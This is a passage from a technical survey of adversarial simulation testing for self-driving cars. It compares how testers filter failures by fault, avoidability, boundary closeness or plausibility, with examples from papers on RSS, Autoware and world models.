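The rules can also make the opponent too weak to find failures. *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (2020) uses opponents that obey traffic rules and avoid moves that would make them liable for an accident. The tested car usually avoided collisions if it drove conservatively or took extreme evasive action. This is encouraging if the rules describe the car's surroundings well, but the result doesn't cover opponents who break them.

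Testers can also use driving data to limit how simulated opponents behave. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) compares an opponent that follows patterns learned from human driving with a baseline opponent. The baseline caused about 21% more collisions for the tested car and changed lanes 45 times as often. It also produced odd crashes, such as two cars colliding rear to rear. The constraint therefore removed much strange driving but also lost a modest number of collisions. It may also remove strange driving that happens on real roads, because recordings contain few examples of it.

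### Counting only failures the car is responsible for

Corso and colleagues changed the reward in adaptive stress testing so that a collision counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. They defined an improper response using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions happen if everyone follows them. RSS computes a safe distance from the speeds, the reaction time and assumed limits on acceleration and braking. When two road users are closer than that both lengthwise and sideways, each must respond in a prescribed way, for example by braking at no less than a minimum rate.

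To test the new reward, they trained one search with it and another with the usual reward, using a single pedestrian, and drew 1,000 disturbance trajectories from each. With the usual reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it slowed down. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them. In one run, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, which gives an engineer something to fix.

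They warn that the assumed limits affect which failures the search finds, and the effect is large in the braking example. Suppose the assumed limit is that lead cars brake at most 3 metres per second squared harder than expected, and the rules put the lead car at fault for anything beyond that. The filter then discards the most likely failure, where a is 3.84. The most likely remaining failure, at b = 2 and a = 3, makes the sensor look like the main cause. Under the disturbance model, the filter discards about 86% of all collisions, because they have a above 3.

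Avoiding a collision also benefits passengers when someone else is at fault. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, tests for the cases that a strict fault filter would drop. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes tests of conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action.

Corso and colleagues also tried a reward for finding failures that differ from earlier ones, with no rule about blame. In the two-car scenario, it changed the 25 failures as follows:

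| Type of failure | Usual reward | Reward for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian caused the failure | 25 | 15 |
| Car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car came too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving policy. This reward needs no assumption about who is at fault, but more than half of the failures it found were still no use for repairing the car. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

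### Counting only avoidable collisions

A tester can also ask whether a different controller would have avoided the crash, whoever caused it. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a collision avoidable if changing the settings of the car's path planner prevents it. They compared the usual industrial practice, which is to find a collision and then look for settings that avoid it, with a search for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, including some where the two-step search found none. They explain that the two-step search's first step may converge on collisions too severe for any setting to avoid.

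The braking example shows the same problem. If the best possible controller gains 5 metres, collisions are avoidable down to a gap of −5 metres. A search for the lowest robustness always returns the collision with a gap of −9 metres, which is unavoidable, even though about 80% of the colliding pairs within the input bounds are avoidable. Under the disturbance model, the avoidable share is 96%.

In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object that changing the planner's settings can't fix an error in its logic, or in perception or control. A collision caused by such an error would count as unavoidable even though a better program could prevent it. They instead count a scenario as avoidable if the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's model of a careful human driver doesn't crash in it.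 The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared.

A difference of one metre can determine whether the careful driver avoids a collision. Suppose the tested car drives at 20 km/h in the second lane from the centre, and an oncoming car makes a U-turn at 10 km/h. The careful driver hits the oncoming car if it starts turning 15 metres away, but not if it starts 16 metres away.

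This driver only brakes, so a collision that steering could prevent counts as unavoidable and the filter drops it. Tran and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that any system should meet. One sentence in the paper calls a scenario avoidable when braking fails, but the formal definition and the experiments use the opposite meaning.

Ghazal and colleagues use a cruder check. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the car had either 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The table shows the share of each tool's collisions that counted as avoidable, with the same simulated driver at two speeds.

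| Tool | Target speed about 60 mph | Target speed about 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene (language model without feedback from the runs) | 24% | 79% |
| PAFOT (genetic algorithm) | 31% | 31% |
| Teach-to-Crash (two language models with feedback) | 40% | 80% |

Under their formula, a car needs about 57 metres to stop from 60 mph and about 37 metres from 48 mph. This difference probably explains part of the jump for the two tools that use language models, but not why PAFOT's share stayed the same. The shares depend on the car's speed and how each tool searches, as well as on the car's driving skill.

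The check can also misclassify collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. If the road ahead is clear, it counts the collision as avoidable by braking, although braking would make it worse. Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence that a failure is correctable and propose a more rigorous analysis as future work. The share of collisions counted as avoidable also depends on the definition used. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal vehicle acting about two seconds before the crash could have avoided more than 90% of the collisions its method generated.

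All these filters discard the worst crashes. A controller that can't prevent a collision may still be able to brake earlier and reduce the impact speed, but an engineer who never sees unavoidable collisions won't look for that improvement.

### Searching near the boundary

A search can also aim for runs that barely fail or barely succeed, since a small change in the controller could alter the outcome. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) calls these glancing cases and looks for the run whose robustness is closest to zero on either side.

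Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, minimise the cost

(1 + s) · (v² + t²),

where v is the relative speed at impact, s is the share of the car's side that the impact covers, and t is the shortest time to collision during the run. If the cars collide, t is 0. If they don't, the formula uses the speed and overlap they would have had if they had kept going. A touch at 1 metre per second over a tenth of the side costs 1.1. A near miss with a time to collision of 1 second and a possible impact at 2 metres per second over the same area costs 5.5. A crash at 15 metres per second over the whole side costs 450, so the search avoids it.

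They compared two ways of minimising this cost, an ordinary falsification optimiser and a tree search. The tree search grows a tree of partial simulations, continues from promising points in it and favours situations it hasn't seen before. In an open scenario, the optimiser reached lower costs. In a harder one, three other cars were between the tested car and the car that the search controlled. Over 100 attempts with each method, the tree search got its car into the tested car's lane 28 times and caused 11 collisions. The optimiser got its car into that lane 5 times and caused 2 collisions, because it usually steered into one of the cars in between.

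The boundary criterion gives little information about blame or likelihood. In the optimiser's only low-speed collision, which had a lower cost than any collision from the tree search, the other car pulled into the tested car's lane, accelerated and hit the tested car from behind as it tried to escape. A responsibility filter would probably discard that crash. In the braking example, every pair on the line 3b + 2a = 12 has a gap of zero, so a boundary search may return any of them. The most likely failure is also on that line, but identifying it requires the disturbance model.

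A search guided by the size of the margin can also miss logic faults. In the second fault of the braking controller, the gap is still almost 18 metres when the sensor error is just above −2. At −2 the controller stops braking and the cars crash at speed. No run in between has a gap near zero, so the search has no shrinking margin to follow towards this fault. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the boundary from the careful driver model and running the tested system on scenarios just on the avoidable side of it.

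### The worst case inside a plausibility region

Banks face a similar problem when they test whether a portfolio would survive a crisis, since a scenario in which every asset loses all its value is severe but useless. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes fixing a region of plausible scenarios and searching it for the worst loss. It measures plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance from the expected scenario.

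In the braking example, the rule gives the smallest gap among all disturbances within a chosen number k of standard deviations. That gap is 12 − 5k, and it occurs in the direction of the most likely failure.

| Radius k | Worst gap inside the region | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 1.44 | 3.84 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 3.5 | −5.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

The most likely failure is the worst case within the smallest radius that contains a failure. At radius 3, the engineer also learns from the worst case how severe a fairly plausible collision can be, which the most likely failure doesn't show. The best controller can close the gap of −3, so this failure is both severe and repairable. The corner at −9 is 4.24 standard deviations away, outside this radius.

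The tester has to choose a radius instead of input bounds, which is hard when a run has many disturbances. In the earlier example, the system fails when 100 independent sensor errors add up to 24. A region that contains 99% of all runs needs a radius of about 11.7. In its worst case, every error is about 1.17 in the same direction and they add up to about 117. A sum that large has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the radius instead of the share of runs inside it. At radius 3 the worst sum is 30, which is still a failure and far less extreme. But ordinary runs lie about 10 from the center of the region, so practically none fall within that radius.

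The rule also uses distances defined by the disturbance model, so errors in the model affect the rule's results. It doesn't account for whether any controller could have prevented the worst case.

### Natural failing inputs for learned systems

Implausible failures are a particular worry with neural networks, which can fail on inputs with tiny, artificial changes. An engineer may reasonably ask whether a network also fails on inputs that could occur in ordinary use.

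Shi and colleagues studied this for world models, networks that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. Robots and game-playing programs use them to plan. The search for situations where the model predicts badly can change only settings that the environment accepts, such as where an object starts, and can't alter pixels. In the main test, the world model predicts what happens when an agent pushes a block towards a goal, and the search can try 64 of 12,016 permitted starting situations. Each situation's score is based on the average of the largest errors over several random seeds, with a penalty if too little happens in the run.

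Over 64 repetitions, the BasinLens method found a situation with a score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of searches, compared with 40.6% for standard Bayesian optimisation and 10.9% for random search. The advantage over random search is clear. The difference from Bayesian optimisation at this threshold could be chance (p = 0.061), though BasinLens was also better on average over a range of thresholds. In simpler input spaces, ordinary methods did as well or better.

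A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will tend to pick lucky ones, so they tested the selected inputs again:

- On 16 new random seeds, the selected inputs had a mean error score of 1.311, against 1.186 for the environment's default start. The errors therefore recurred, but they were only about a tenth larger.
- In a separate test with 3,510 starting situations, they changed one setting at a time to its neighbouring value. Situations around the worst inputs averaged 1.252, against 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. These failures fill small regions and are not isolated points.

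The second check would help with any implausible counterexample. If a failure still occurs after small permitted changes, ordinary variation is more likely to produce it, and it is less likely to depend on a single odd coincidence.

Shi and colleagues stress that valid inputs aren't necessarily common, and they don't estimate how often the failures would occur in use. They also didn't run an unrestricted search on the same models, so their results don't show how many failures they excluded by searching only valid inputs.

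Tran and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and six neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. The oncoming car made a U-turn or swerved around an obstacle at 10 or 15 km/h. The careful driver would have avoided a collision in every scenario, but 176 of 426 runs still ended in a collision. In the swerve scenarios with the tested car at 14 km/h, one of the six networks avoided a collision in all 18 runs, while the other five collided in 89 of their 90 runs.

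These scenarios needed no search for extreme inputs, and the failures led to a repair that worked. In one of Autoware's U-turn crashes, the software predicted that the oncoming car would drive diagonally off the road, and it corrected the prediction only 0.7 seconds before impact. Adding an emergency brake that triggers when a collision is less than 2 seconds away cut Autoware's swerve collisions from 44 of 72 runs to 3 and eliminated all of the U-turn collisions. Tran and colleagues didn't measure how often the brake would trigger when there is no danger.
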